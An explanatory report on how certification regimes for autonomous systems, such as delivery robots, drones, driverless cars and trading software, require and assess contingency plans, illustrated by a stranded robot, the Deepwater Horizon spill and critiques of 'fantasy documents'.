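# Contingency plans for failures, unforeseen behaviour and security breaches in autonomous systems: what certification requires and how the plans are assessed

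## What a contingency plan is and where certification comes in

A contingency plan sets out in advance how to respond to an event that normal operation cannot handle. It specifies what triggers the response, who acts, what means they use, and how operation resumes. Many of the authorities that approve autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones, automated ships and trading systems, ask applicants for such a plan before deployment. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Depending on the industry, the approval may be called a type approval, permit, licence or authorisation. Here, "certification framework" means any regime that requires such approval.

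A hypothetical case shows the parts of a contingency plan. On a wet evening, a 40 kg delivery robot halts halfway across a four-lane street and stops responding to the control room. When the traffic lights change, cars begin to steer around it.

In this company's plan, the *trigger* is any robot that stands still on a carriageway for fifteen seconds or sends no signal for ten, whatever the reason. The controller on duty has the *authority to act* without ringing a manager first, and may also halt every other robot in the district. The *action* follows a fixed order. The controller locks the wheels over a second radio channel so that the robot cannot lurch forward while someone is lifting it, asks the city's traffic centre to hold the lights, and then sends the nearest field worker. The *people and equipment* are a worker within ten minutes' reach whenever robots are out, a van, cones and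 a key that releases the brakes. *Notification* goes to the police at once, the manufacturer within the hour and the permit office by the next day. *Recovery* covers taking the robot to the depot, copying the logs before anybody reboots it, and finding out why it stopped. The *conditions for restarting* set out who may put the robot back on the street and on what evidence, so that the company doesn't have to decide this the same evening while customers are waiting.

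Real requirements contain much the same parts, though seldom all in one place. *OSO 8*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on procedures for drone operators, calls for criteria the crew can use to recognise each emergency, a clear division of duties, a list of contacts such as air traffic control and the fire brigade, and training in carrying out the procedures under stress. In the United States, the FAA's *Coordination of emergency response planning* (2024) is a short aviation rule, mostly about authority. The plan must cover how emergency authority is delegated throughout the organisation and which employee does what, and a named senior executive must approve it. The Australian regulator CASA offers drone operators a template that covers the steps from immediate assessment to post-incident review and the continuation of operations.

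Computing guidance covers recovery and restarting most fully. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) divides the response into activation and notification, recovery, and "reconstitution", in which staff test the restored system before returning it to normal use. It also includes exercises and regular updates in planning, since staff and equipment change. The guide concerns servers and networks, where most of the harm is the outage itself and there is pressure to switch back on. A robot that can run somebody over is often safest left off, so the conditions for restarting it matter more than they do for a payroll system.

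### Three kinds of event

A stopped robot looks the same from the control room whatever the cause, but the company's next step should depend a great deal on why the robot stopped.

Suppose the robot's motor controller has burnt out, which is a major failure. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of safety assurance for automated driving, describes how engineers deal with component faults under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic failures. They model the system, trace the effects of each fault, and remove or mitigate the dangerous ones. A plan for this kind of failure can be fairly conventional. Staff fetch the robot, replace the part, check other robots with parts from the same batch, and test before release.

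Now suppose the robot stopped although no part had failed. Its vision software mistook the glare of headlamps on wet road markings for the edge of a kerb. If the developer had never identified this as possible, it is unforeseen behaviour, a term that applies whether or not a part is broken. Technicians at the depot find no fault, and a replacement will stop in the same place on the next wet evening, as may every robot with the same software. There is nothing to repair until somebody understands the cause, so in the meantime the company has to shrink the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard driving definition of this term: the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the automation, including limits of geography, weather-related environment, time of day and type of road. The company might, for example, keep its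 robots off that street after rain.

Burton and McDermid discuss a second car standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by a design's limits. A circumstance that exposes such a limit is called a "triggering condition". Developers are supposed to discover as many of these as they can, then argue that the undiscovered ones are acceptably unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how many undiscovered conditions are acceptable, and they argue that some will inevitably remain in complex systems. If they are right, a contingency plan for such a system is incomplete if it covers only known weaknesses.

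The last possibility is that somebody with a stolen maintenance password halted the robot. This is a security breach, meaning unauthorised access to, or control over, the system or the services it depends on. Unlike a burnt-out part, an intruder can react to the repair and stop the robot again as soon as the company restarts it. The intruder may also be reading the responders' messages, and may control the channel that carries the stop command. Staff therefore have to shut the intruder out and move to a channel they can trust before they restart anything. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) recall attacks on conventional systems: Stuxnet, which corrupted software at an Iranian enrichment plant in 2010, an attack on the control of power distribution in Ukraine in 2015, and CarShark, which took control of an ordinary car in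 2010. Autonomous systems inherit the same weaknesses from the conventional software they run on, and they have new ones, such as classifiers that can be fooled by specially made images.

The controller at twenty to six knows none of this, so the first minutes of the plan have to work without a diagnosis. The trigger has to rest on what the controller can observe (a stationary robot, no reply), and the fallback channel has to be one that an intruder is unlikely to control as well. The diagnosis comes later and mainly determines what recovery involves and when the robots may go out again. The causes can also combine. A worn sensor may lead to behaviour that nobody had foreseen, and an intruder may exploit a weakness that the developer never found.

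Rules cover the three kinds unevenly. The CAA's minimum list of emergencies has 22 entries, including fire, loss of the control signal, structural failure and pilot incapacitation, but it does not include an intruder. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European Union's method for assessing the risk of drone operations. It excludes security from that method, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. An applicant could therefore complete the whole assessment without preparing for a hijacked drone, unless the authority asks.

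### Prevention, fail-safes, continuity and insurance

Applicants sometimes offer a substitute for a contingency plan, and the most tempting is prevention, such as a sealed connector, a better-trained vision system or a stronger password. Prevention makes problems rarer, but Swanson and colleagues treat it as a separate step, before planners choose recovery strategies, and they note that eliminating every risk is virtually impossible. An applicant who is asked what happens when a robot is stuck in a crossing can't answer with figures on how rarely robots get stuck.

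An automatic fail-safe is a reaction built into the machine, such as braking when contact is lost. It is meant to put the machine in a safe state, the condition in which the risk is as low as circumstances allow. In the invented case, the fail-safe may well have worked perfectly, but it left a forty-kilogram robot standing in front of traffic, and somebody still had to come and move it.

A contingency plan in the broad sense covers three things that the CAA names separately. The CAA's "contingency procedures" deal with an abnormal situation and should either return the flight to normal or end it safely. Its "emergency procedures" limit the effects of a failure that leads to an emergency. Its "emergency response plan" deals with what may follow once control is lost, for instance after a crash or a flyaway, and does not cover steering the aircraft. Because the CAA uses "contingency" only for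 the first, a drone operator who hears the word might reasonably submit only those procedures.

Business continuity means keeping customers served, perhaps by using bicycle couriers while the robots are off the street. Swanson and colleagues define a business continuity plan as one that sustains an organisation's processes, such as payroll or customer service, during and after a disruption. Continuity can conflict with safety. For example, a sales manager wants the robots back tomorrow, while the safety manager may want them in the depot for a week. Actual documents often combine the two aims. The KCAA's *Emergency Response Planning* (2026), a circular from the Kenyan civil aviation authority, lists the safe continuation of essential operations as one purpose of an emergency response plan. Swanson and colleagues concede that the field has lacked universally accepted definitions, so an assessor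 is probably better off checking which parts a plan contains than relying on its title.

Liability insurance pays for harm after it has happened. It may compensate the cyclist who swerved, but it does not provide for anyone to go to the crossing. EASA leaves both liability and insurance out of its risk method, so a drone operator has to deal with them separately.

### What an authority approves, and where the plan attaches

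Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with regulations. What the body examines varies.

Product approval covers a design. For an aircraft type certificate, for example, engineers and officials examine the machine's brakes, sensors and built-in reactions to faults. Operator approval covers a particular use by a particular applicant. EASA offers a risk method for authorising drone operations in this way when a full type certificate might be out of proportion to the risk. The applicant describes where and how the drone will fly, works out the risk to people on the ground and in the air, and submits a portfolio of evidence. Organisation approval covers how a company manages safety in general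 through a safety management system, which is a set of standing arrangements for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and checking that safety measures work. The FAA rule on emergency response plans applies to organisations that must have such a system.

A contingency plan belongs mainly to the operator or the organisation, because they employ the people and own the vans. Testing the robot cannot show that a field worker is ten minutes away. But the manufacturer has things the operator lacks, including the means to interpret the logs and change the software. In the case of the wet road markings, a delivery company that bought its robots from another company can do little more than keep them indoors. Two of the aviation provisions help with this. The CAA tells operators to use the designer's procedures where available, and the FAA requires an organisation to coordinate its plan with those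 of the other organisations it has to work with. An assessor who reads only one company's plan may miss much of the response when the manufacturer and operator are separate companies.

Applicants may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fisher and colleagues use the wider term "assurance case", which can also cover concerns such as security. The contingency plan supports particular claims in that argument. If the delivery company claims that no robot will block a carriageway for longer than ten minutes, its evidence is staff rotas, travel times and drill records. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the rule requires a document, a demonstrated capability or a measured result. The operational design domain limits the claim. Drills on dry afternoons are weak evidence of performance on a wet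 evening in the rush hour. Topcu and colleagues write more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context.

### The person who used to be there

A human courier whose handcart lost a wheel on the same crossing would have dragged it to the kerb, waved the cars past and phoned the depot, and nobody would have thought to put those steps in an approval document.

Older certification relied heavily on people like the courier. Topcu and colleagues point out that certification is complicated and costly even for conventional aircraft and nuclear plants, where the operating environment can be kept within tight limits and humans handle exceptional situations. Fisher and colleagues found that system requirements assume any trained driver, pilot or operator will behave professionally, without saying what this means. For example, a pilot may recognise a sound as bad without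 having heard it before. A remote pilot whose drone is about to crash should understand that it is better to warn air traffic control and cross a geofence (a boundary set in software) around empty land than to obey the geofence and come down in a town. In a two-page follow-up, *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote that existing standards seemed to assume either a human who could quickly resolve any conflict or a system with no real ability to decide for itself in unanticipated situations. The only exception they named was BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots.

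According to the 2020 paper, certifiers also often assume that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. An incomplete list did limited damage while a trained person was present to deal with hazards missing from it. Without that person, the system can be left with no response to an unlisted hazard. Software that keeps learning after approval makes this worse because its behaviour may change. A contingency plan that covers only listed emergencies has the same weakness, which is another reason to use triggers that do not depend on knowing the cause.

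Someone now has to arrange in advance what the courier did in half a minute. The robot needs a brake that a stranger can release and a telephone number on its casing, and the person who answers has to know what the robot weighs and whether it might start moving.

In 2020 Topcu and colleagues described certification and regulation for autonomous systems as "at best, in their infancy". They wrote that developers cannot deploy at scale without assurance, yet complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. An authority that approves a system under those conditions accepts that some failures will appear only in use, which is a good reason to ask for a contingency plan. Binding requirements now exist for fully driverless road vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption of the first international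 regulation for such systems to 24 June 2026.

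## What a rule can require: a document, a capability or a result

A rule on contingency plans can require a document, a capability or a result. Suppose the permit office in the delivery robots' city wants to be sure that a stranded robot will not block a street for long. It could require the company to submit a written plan. It could send an inspector to watch the staff fetch a robot from a crossing. Or it could set a time limit, such as ten minutes from the first alarm to a clear carriageway, and fine the company whenever it takes longer.

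A *document requirement* obliges the applicant company to have a plan that covers listed subjects. The company is in breach if it has no plan, or if the plan omits one of those subjects, such as notification. An official can check this quickly at a desk, but it is also the easiest requirement to satisfy without making anyone safer. The company can buy a template, fill in the city's name and never hire the field worker who is supposed to be ten minutes away. The document still has some value, because somebody has to decide on paper who may halt the fleet, and an investigator can later compare what the company did with what it wrote.

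A *capability requirement* obliges the applicant to show that it can carry out the plan. Nuclear regulators, for example, watch plant operators rehearse their response to an accident. The robot company would be in breach if the van had no driver on the night shift or the brake key did not fit, even if nothing had gone wrong on the street. The company can comply without becoming safer by choosing an easy rehearsal, with one robot, a dry morning and a worker who knows the time and place. A few successes also prove little about reliability. A company whose response works three times out of four has about a 42% chance of passing three yearly tests in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

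A *result requirement* sets the outcome and leaves the method to the applicant. Some driverless-car rules limit how long a company may take to answer a call from the emergency services, and a company that exceeds the limit is in breach. However, an applicant can meet a limit without achieving its purpose. A robot that must halt within two seconds can halt on a tram track, and a company that must clear the road within ten minutes of an alarm can set the alarm to go off late. Emergencies are also rare, so an authority that measures only real ones learns nothing until the first has happened. One solution is to set the limit on something that can be tested beforehand, such as the speed of an alert.

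### Where real rules stand

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, imposes the weakest duty of the rules discussed here. The provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and makes technical and organisational measures compulsory. Robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A supplier that writes no plan is therefore not in breach for that reason alone, so long as it can point to other measures. The provision sets no figure for "as resilient as possible", so an authority would probably struggle to prove a breach against a supplier whose measures looked reasonable.

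The provision does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these dates as fixed.

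Even then, Article 15 will not directly govern many machines that move about in public. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Omnibus exempted products under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission can set health and safety requirements for their AI under that regulation instead. A delivery robot would probably count as machinery. Motor vehicles and civil drones fall under section B of the annex, where the Act leaves such requirements to each sector's law.

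In the United States, federal agencies authorise their information systems against a catalogue of controls from NIST, the national standards institute. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists the contingency plan as control CP-2 and its testing as CP-4. CP-2 requires a document and specifies its contents in detail. The plan must identify essential functions, set recovery objectives and priorities, assign roles to people and list their contact details, and provide for full restoration without weakening the system's original protections. The organisation must also keep the plan current and protect it from disclosure and tampering.

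CP-4 adds a capability requirement. The organisation must test the plan "to determine the effectiveness of the plan and the readiness to execute" it, review the results and fix any problems. The organisation chooses how often to test and by what method. The methods that NIST suggests range from checklists and tabletop discussions to simulations that fully interrupt the system. An organisation that uses a checklist every three years can therefore comply, as can one that shuts down its live system every quarter. Optional additions include one in which the organisation deliberately disrupts its own system to see what fails. The U.S. Department of Education (2023) applies both CP-2 and CP-4 to its systems at low, moderate and high impact levels, so even its low-impact systems need a plan and a test.

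A blank can also make a requirement look stronger than it is. One of the additions to CP-2 calls for the organisation to plan to resume its functions within a set time, which sounds like a result. *Contingency Planning*, from FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, fills in that time by referring to the service-level agreement, the contract between the provider and its customer. A provider that has agreed to three days therefore satisfies the requirement with a plan to resume within three days. The customer may have bargained hard, but the provider still helped set its own target.

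The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) combines all three kinds of requirement. It governs algorithmic trading, in which software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order. Article 14 first requires a document in which an investment firm sets out its continuity arrangements. These must cover the loss of staff, data centres or suppliers; staff training; a policy on using the emergency cancellation; and other ways of managing open orders and positions. The firm must also "review and test" the arrangements every year, which adds a capability requirement.

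Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which lets it "cancel immediately", in an emergency, some or all of its open orders at every trading venue to which it connects. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm can use procedures and separate switches instead of one button or piece of software, provided that a single decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders at once. An assessor can test this by having the firm trigger the cancellation in a test environment and checking which orders remain open. A companion rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), provides for exchanges to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to, so the emergency stop does not depend entirely on the firm whose system has failed.

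Regulation 2017/589 sets figures for some of the results it requires. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm's systems must withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A firm can still comply without being safer. Staff must act on an alert "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no time limit, so a firm could receive an alert in four seconds and spend ten minutes deciding what to do. Cancelling open orders does nothing about shares that the software has already bought. The firm's own risk staff write the yearly validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and its senior managers approve it.

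Article 14 requires a firm to be able to shut down its software without creating disorderly trading conditions. Authorities for moving machines could usefully adopt a similar condition, because other traders may suffer when a large firm's orders suddenly disappear, much as drivers do when a robot stops abruptly on a crossing.

| Rule | What the applicant must do | Strength | How to comply without being safer |
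|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act, Article 15(4) | Make the system "as resilient as possible"; a backup plan is optional | Weaker than a document requirement | Take other measures and write no plan |
| NIST, CP-2 | Write a plan with listed contents and keep it current | Document | Fill in a template |
| NIST, CP-4 | Test the plan, at intervals and by methods of its own choosing | Capability | Choose a checklist |
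| European Commission, 2017/589, Article 14 | Write down continuity arrangements; review and test them yearly | Document and capability | Rehearse the easiest scenario |
| European Commission, 2017/589, Article 12 | Be able to cancel all open orders at once | Capability | Own the switch and hesitate to use it |
| European Commission, 2017/589, Article 16(5) | Generate an alert within five seconds | Result | React slowly to a prompt alert |

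### The argument for making a plan a condition of approval

These rules take applicants time and money, so they need a justification. The argument for them is roughly that some failures will get past prevention, that a prepared response reduces the harm they do, and that firms left to themselves spend too little on preparing. It also requires that assessors can tell a good plan from a bad one, so that making approval depend on the plan leads to better responses.

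The Deepwater Horizon disaster is relevant to all three kinds of requirement, although a drilling rig is not an autonomous system. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while its crew was completing a well for the oil company BP. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP had filed a response plan with its regulator before the accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling compared the response with such plans in a report of January 2011.

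*Some failures will get past prevention.* The commission concluded that the blowout was preventable and traced it to identifiable mistakes by BP and two contractors. The companies could have prevented the accident but did not, and the last barrier, a stack of valves on the sea floor called the blowout preventer, did not stop the blowout either. Even when an accident is preventable, spending on prevention does not remove the need for a contingency plan, because people will sometimes fail to do what would have worked. Autonomous systems can also have dangerous conditions that developers have not discovered, as Burton and McDermid describe. The premise seems safe, but it does not establish how often failures will happen or how bad they will be, so it cannot by itself justify an expensive plan for a system whose failures are rare and mild.

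*A prepared response reduces harm.* At the time of the blowout, BP's exploration plan named only one remedy, a relief well, which is a second hole drilled to reach the first and would take months. BP's engineers had to invent ways of capping the well while it was flowing. It flowed for about twelve weeks at roughly a third of a million barrels a week, so a cap ready even one week sooner would have prevented a great deal of pollution. The National Commission agreed that the containment effort would have benefited from preparation.

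Cleaning up the oil afterwards is a harder case. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during the spill, the sociologist set recovering 20% of the oil as a modest standard of success and wrote that no response on open water had ever met it. If so, a company could rehearse its clean-up every month and still lose most of the oil. Some in the industry argued that more research would not have helped. The commission called this speculative, since nobody had invested enough to find out, and noted that several promising techniques appeared soon after the spill. The premise therefore holds when a technique works or could be made to work with some effort, as with cancelling orders or dragging a robot to the kerb. It does not hold for a plan built on a technique that has never worked, however well the staff know the plan.

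*Firms left to themselves spend too little.* A firm pays to prepare every year, while much of the harm falls on other people and may never come. Clarke put the cost of keeping the rig working at nearly a million dollars a day, which is a strong reason to hurry. The commission found that the major oil companies had committed minimal resources to their own research on spill response, and that clean-up contractors had little money for such research. Government also underspent, as Congress had never appropriated even half of the research money that its 1990 law authorised.

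The premise is weaker where the firm itself stands to lose. A runaway trading program can ruin its owner, which gives trading firms a reason to buy good controls without being told to. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports on a joint inspection exercise that followed a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built in controls that block bad orders before they reach the exchange, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA also points out that such orders endanger the market as well as the firm, and the firm has less reason to pay for protecting the market.

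Firms' underinvestment in preparation is also an argument for heavier liability, which would leave them free to choose how they prepare. Liability works less well when the damage could exceed the firm's assets, or when it is hard to prove who caused it. Conditions of approval have the advantage that firms must meet them before an accident can happen.

Assessors can find omissions by reading a firm's documents. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, applies its own version of the EU trading rules, and its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) compares the self-assessments of ten firms. Quality had improved since an earlier review in 2018, but some firms had out-of-date policies, and some had skipped whole subjects, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator then used attestations,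 formal assurances that a firm will make the improvements, with two of the firms. It is much harder to judge from documents whether a response described in fluent detail would work, and the evidence on this from the Gulf of Mexico is discouraging.

### BP's plan and the charge of fantasy

Before the spill, offshore operators had to submit their response plans for approval to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the federal regulator. In a notice, MMS (2006) encouraged each company to file one regional plan for all its facilities in the Gulf. The federal spill rules went beyond documents, with sections on exercises and on verifying equipment.

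BP had planned for a blowout. According to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), its worst case for an exploratory well was up to 250,000 barrels a day, about five times the average rate at which the well eventually flowed. An assessor checking only whether the plan covered a severe enough scenario could have approved it. The environmental watchdog PEER quotes an assurance in the plan that people and equipment "in sufficient quantities" would be on the way within hours, even in the worst case. But the National Commission found that it soon became evident after the accident that "the response capacity indicated in industry's spill response plans did not exist".

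The text of BP's plan showed signs of this. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that it listed walruses among the sensitive wildlife of the Gulf, where there are none. BP's plan was not unusual. Oil Change International describes a congressional hearing on the plans of five oil companies, all written by the same small subcontractor in Texas. Four mentioned walruses, and three gave the telephone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005. For an assessor, the telephone number is a more useful example than the walruses, because a single call would have exposed the error.

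The regulator also had few people to check what BP was telling it. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), drawing on the commission's staff, reports that at most four or five MMS employees in Houston were overseeing BP's efforts to stop the flow. It also reports that a representative of Transocean, the rig's owner, took nearly ten days to discover that the blowout preventer's plumbing was different from what it appeared to be, because Transocean had altered it without properly recording the change.

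Clarke had been writing about such plans since the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska in 1989. In the public library of Valdez, where the Alaskan pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, which he came to call "fantasy documents", a term he developed in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His summary of the book describes plans that convince audiences "that dangerous systems are safe, that experts are in charge". The book's cases include plans for delivering the post after a nuclear war and for evacuating crowded Long Island after a reactor accident.

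The Alaskan figures show how such a plan gets written. The industry said it could deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). The breakdown that Clarke reproduces is for a spill of 4,000 barrels. Of these, 400 evaporate or weather away, skimmers collect 1,000 and another 1,000 disperse. The remaining 1,600 reach the shore, where crews recover 1,500. The industry expected to collect 2,500 barrels, or about 62% of the spill, roughly three times the standard that Clarke says nobody had ever met on open water. He explains that the planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where success is possible, and applied them with little change to large ones.

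In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) finds the same step elsewhere in it. Electricity companies deal with storms all the time, so they based their plans for a reactor accident on their storm plans. Presenting the unfamiliar event as a larger version of a familiar one turns an unmeasurable uncertainty into a risk that an official can accept. According to Guillén, Clarke sees such plans as the product of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, each of which needs something in writing, rather than as a trick by the powerful alone.

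There is a serious objection to requiring plans. If an authority will not license an activity without a plan, and nobody knows how to respond to the worst accident, the applicant has to write a plan with no real basis. It cannot write "we do not know", although Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations admitted this. The authority then has a signed document that makes the activity look safer than it is.

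Clarke objects to planning without relevant experience, so the force of his objection depends on the event. Guillén adds that Clarke does not claim planning is useless, and that he reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Companies have plenty of experience with a stranded robot, but perhaps not with two hundred that strand at once during a flood. A company that simply multiplies its figures for one robot by two hundred is doing what the Alaskan planners did. An assessor can ask where each number in a plan comes from and whether anybody has achieved it under comparable conditions. It would also help if the form allowed a company to answer that no adequate response exists. The authority could then refuse the permit, or restrict the operation to conditions in which the event cannot happen.

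Requiring a demonstration removes some of the temptation to write an unrealistic plan, because such a plan is harder to demonstrate than to write. The National Commission recommended that operators prove their containment equipment "immediately deployable and effective", and that officials verify it. The regulator had already told operators to show that they could deploy such equipment. Its successor, BSEE, returned partly to calculation. BSEE (2012) explains that the agency judges a response strategy by several factors, including the total amount of oil that the listed equipment could recover in a day, calculated by formula. According to BSEE's *Worst Case Discharge Scenarios for Oil and Gas Offshore Facilities*, the current rules require the plan to identify the procedures and contracted resources needed to respond "to the maximum extent practicable". A calculated capacity is stronger evidence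 than a document but weaker than a demonstration, because the skimmers may be real but the formula doesn't show that they will collect that much oil in a rough sea.

A report written after a disaster does not necessarily fix a weak plan. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents too, because organisations produce them to prove that somebody has done something. An authority that relies on such a report may end up with two fantasy documents, the plan and the report.

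### What people gain from planning and rehearsing

People in emergency management usually reply that critics like Clarke focus too much on the document. They argue that much of the benefit comes from planning and rehearsing, because people learn who does what, find out whom they can trust, and practise skills they can use in an emergency the plan does not describe. A plan could therefore be worth making even if its details turn out to be wrong.

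The Gulf spill offers some evidence for this. Career emergency responders in the state governments had participated extensively in planning for spills, but elected state and local officials had not. The officials were used to hurricanes, where the federal government supplies money and support but does not take control of the local response. In an oil spill it does take control, and the National Commission found that the officials misunderstood their own role. Some set up rival structures and tried to control operations, which made the response less efficient. Relations improved over the weeks, and the commission thought earlier contact would have made them more productive when it mattered most.

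Local pressure led to the building of a chain of sand barriers off Louisiana. The commission concluded that the decision to approve them rested mainly on local and regional demands rather than a scientific assessment. Builders had finished about 6% of the project when engineers capped the well. No estimate of the oil it trapped is much above 1,000 barrels, out of more than four million, yet it was the most expensive measure of the response. Officials might have asked for a different measure if they had first spent a few days in exercises with the Coast Guard.

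They might also have asked for the same thing. The elected officials differed from career responders in more than training, since they had to answer to frightened voters, and the commission was looking back at one disaster without a comparison group. Its findings are reasonable evidence that leaving people out of planning causes confusion, but they do not measure how much a given amount of rehearsal helps or how long the benefit lasts. *Mission Impossible* (McConnell and Drennan, 2006) treats planning as a vital part of crisis management and explores how difficult it is to put the ideal into practice, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger conclusion.

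Rehearsing with the actual equipment also helps people discover what is wrong with it. A realistic drill might have revealed Transocean's unrecorded change to the blowout preventer before an emergency. NIST gives a similar reason for deliberately disrupting one's own computer systems, which can reveal unexpected dependencies.

If the reply is right, a plan that a consultant writes for five companies gives their staff none of these benefits, even if everything in it is true. An authority would then do better to ask who helped write the plan, who has rehearsed it, and whether the police and fire crews took part.

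### Whether a plan weakens prevention

A good plan may make people less careful to avoid a failure because they believe they can deal with it. Guillén finds this idea towards the end of *Mission Improbable*, where Clarke suggests that organisations with fantasy plans become less vigilant and miss chances to learn. Elsewhere in the book, the same plans seem to have no effect on daily work. Guillén suspects that the plans do cause harm, but complains that Clarke does not settle a question so central to his argument.

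The Gulf disaster does not settle the question either. The National Commission described a "false sense of security" and a culture of complacency in the industry, but it attributed these to the absence of major crises and the remarkable profits from deep water, not to confidence in the response plans, which quite possibly hardly anyone on the rig had read.

Whatever the size of the effect, an authority can limit the damage by requiring both prevention and response and not letting one make up for the other. The European Commission's trading regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel all its orders. The firm must also have price limits, maximum order sizes, and an automatic cut-out that disables a program after a set number of repeated trades until a designated person switches it back on. However well the firm can cancel orders, it still needs these controls. The permit office could likewise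 refuse to accept a faster van as a reason for letting robots stall more often.

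## Bringing a failing system to a safe state

The first steps of a contingency plan often have to be automatic. A driverless car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so if its main sensor fails, it will have passed several parked cars before a human controller notices. Where and how the car stops largely determines what the people in the plan have to deal with.

A *fallback* is what the system or a person does when normal operation cannot continue. The *fallback* entry in Standardland's glossary of technical standards lists two triggers for a fallback in driving: the car breaches the limits of its operational design domain, or a failure affects its ability to drive. An assessor should examine the fallback separately from the *safe state* it aims for, because a fallback can run without problems and still end in a dangerous place, as the delivery robot's did.

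A *fail-safe* design enters its safe state when something breaks, ideally without any computing. For example, electric power holds a lift's brake open, so a power cut closes it. A *fail-operational* design keeps working after a fault, usually because a duplicate takes over. Some airliners can complete an automatic landing after part of the autopilot fails, since an aircraft a few metres above the runway cannot just stop. In *degraded operation*, the system continues with reduced performance, such as a lower top speed. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, links this to a "Minimum Equipment List" of the parts that must be free of faults in each mode. A car might need every sensor on a fast road in the rain, but fewer on a slow street on a dry day.

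One car can combine redundancy, reduced operation and a safe state. A duplicate brake controller keeps the brakes working after the main one fails, and the car continues at 30 km/h to a lay-by, where it stops in a safe state. If the driving computer fails, a simpler function can still stop the car along its path. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) calls this last resort a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a function of the vehicle, because the automated driving system can no longer control anything.

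### A driverless car's fallback, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out the sequence in some detail. The Commission has since amended the regulation, but the requirements below come from the original text. Suppose a driverless shuttle is on a dual carriageway at dusk when heavy rain begins and its front camera starts to fail.

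The shuttle must diagnose its own faults and recognise when rain, fog, poor light or missing lane markings take it outside its operational design domain. It must also anticipate such exits, so that it can leave the carriageway before forecast rain arrives, for example. The ISO standard does not cover detection methods, because so many events can start a fallback and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. Complying with the standard therefore does not show that a manufacturer's shuttle can detect these events.

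*Judge the remaining capability.* The system must evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If the fault does not significantly compromise performance, the system need only respond safely, perhaps by slowing down. If it can no longer drive, it must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", the regulation's term for the stopping procedure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for whatever braking or steering remains. The weakness of this step is that a faulty system may be assessing itself with faulty data.

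*Choose a stopping place.* The regulation requires the vehicle to stop in "the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) shows how much this place can vary. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might halt at once. ISO describes the aim as the safest achievable stop, not the quickest, and accepts that a car may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in its lane, if this reduces the risk.

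*Signal.* The shuttle alerts its passengers that it is about to stop and warns other road users, typically with its hazard lights. It also has to report a major failure immediately to the on-board or remote operator, if the safety concept includes one.

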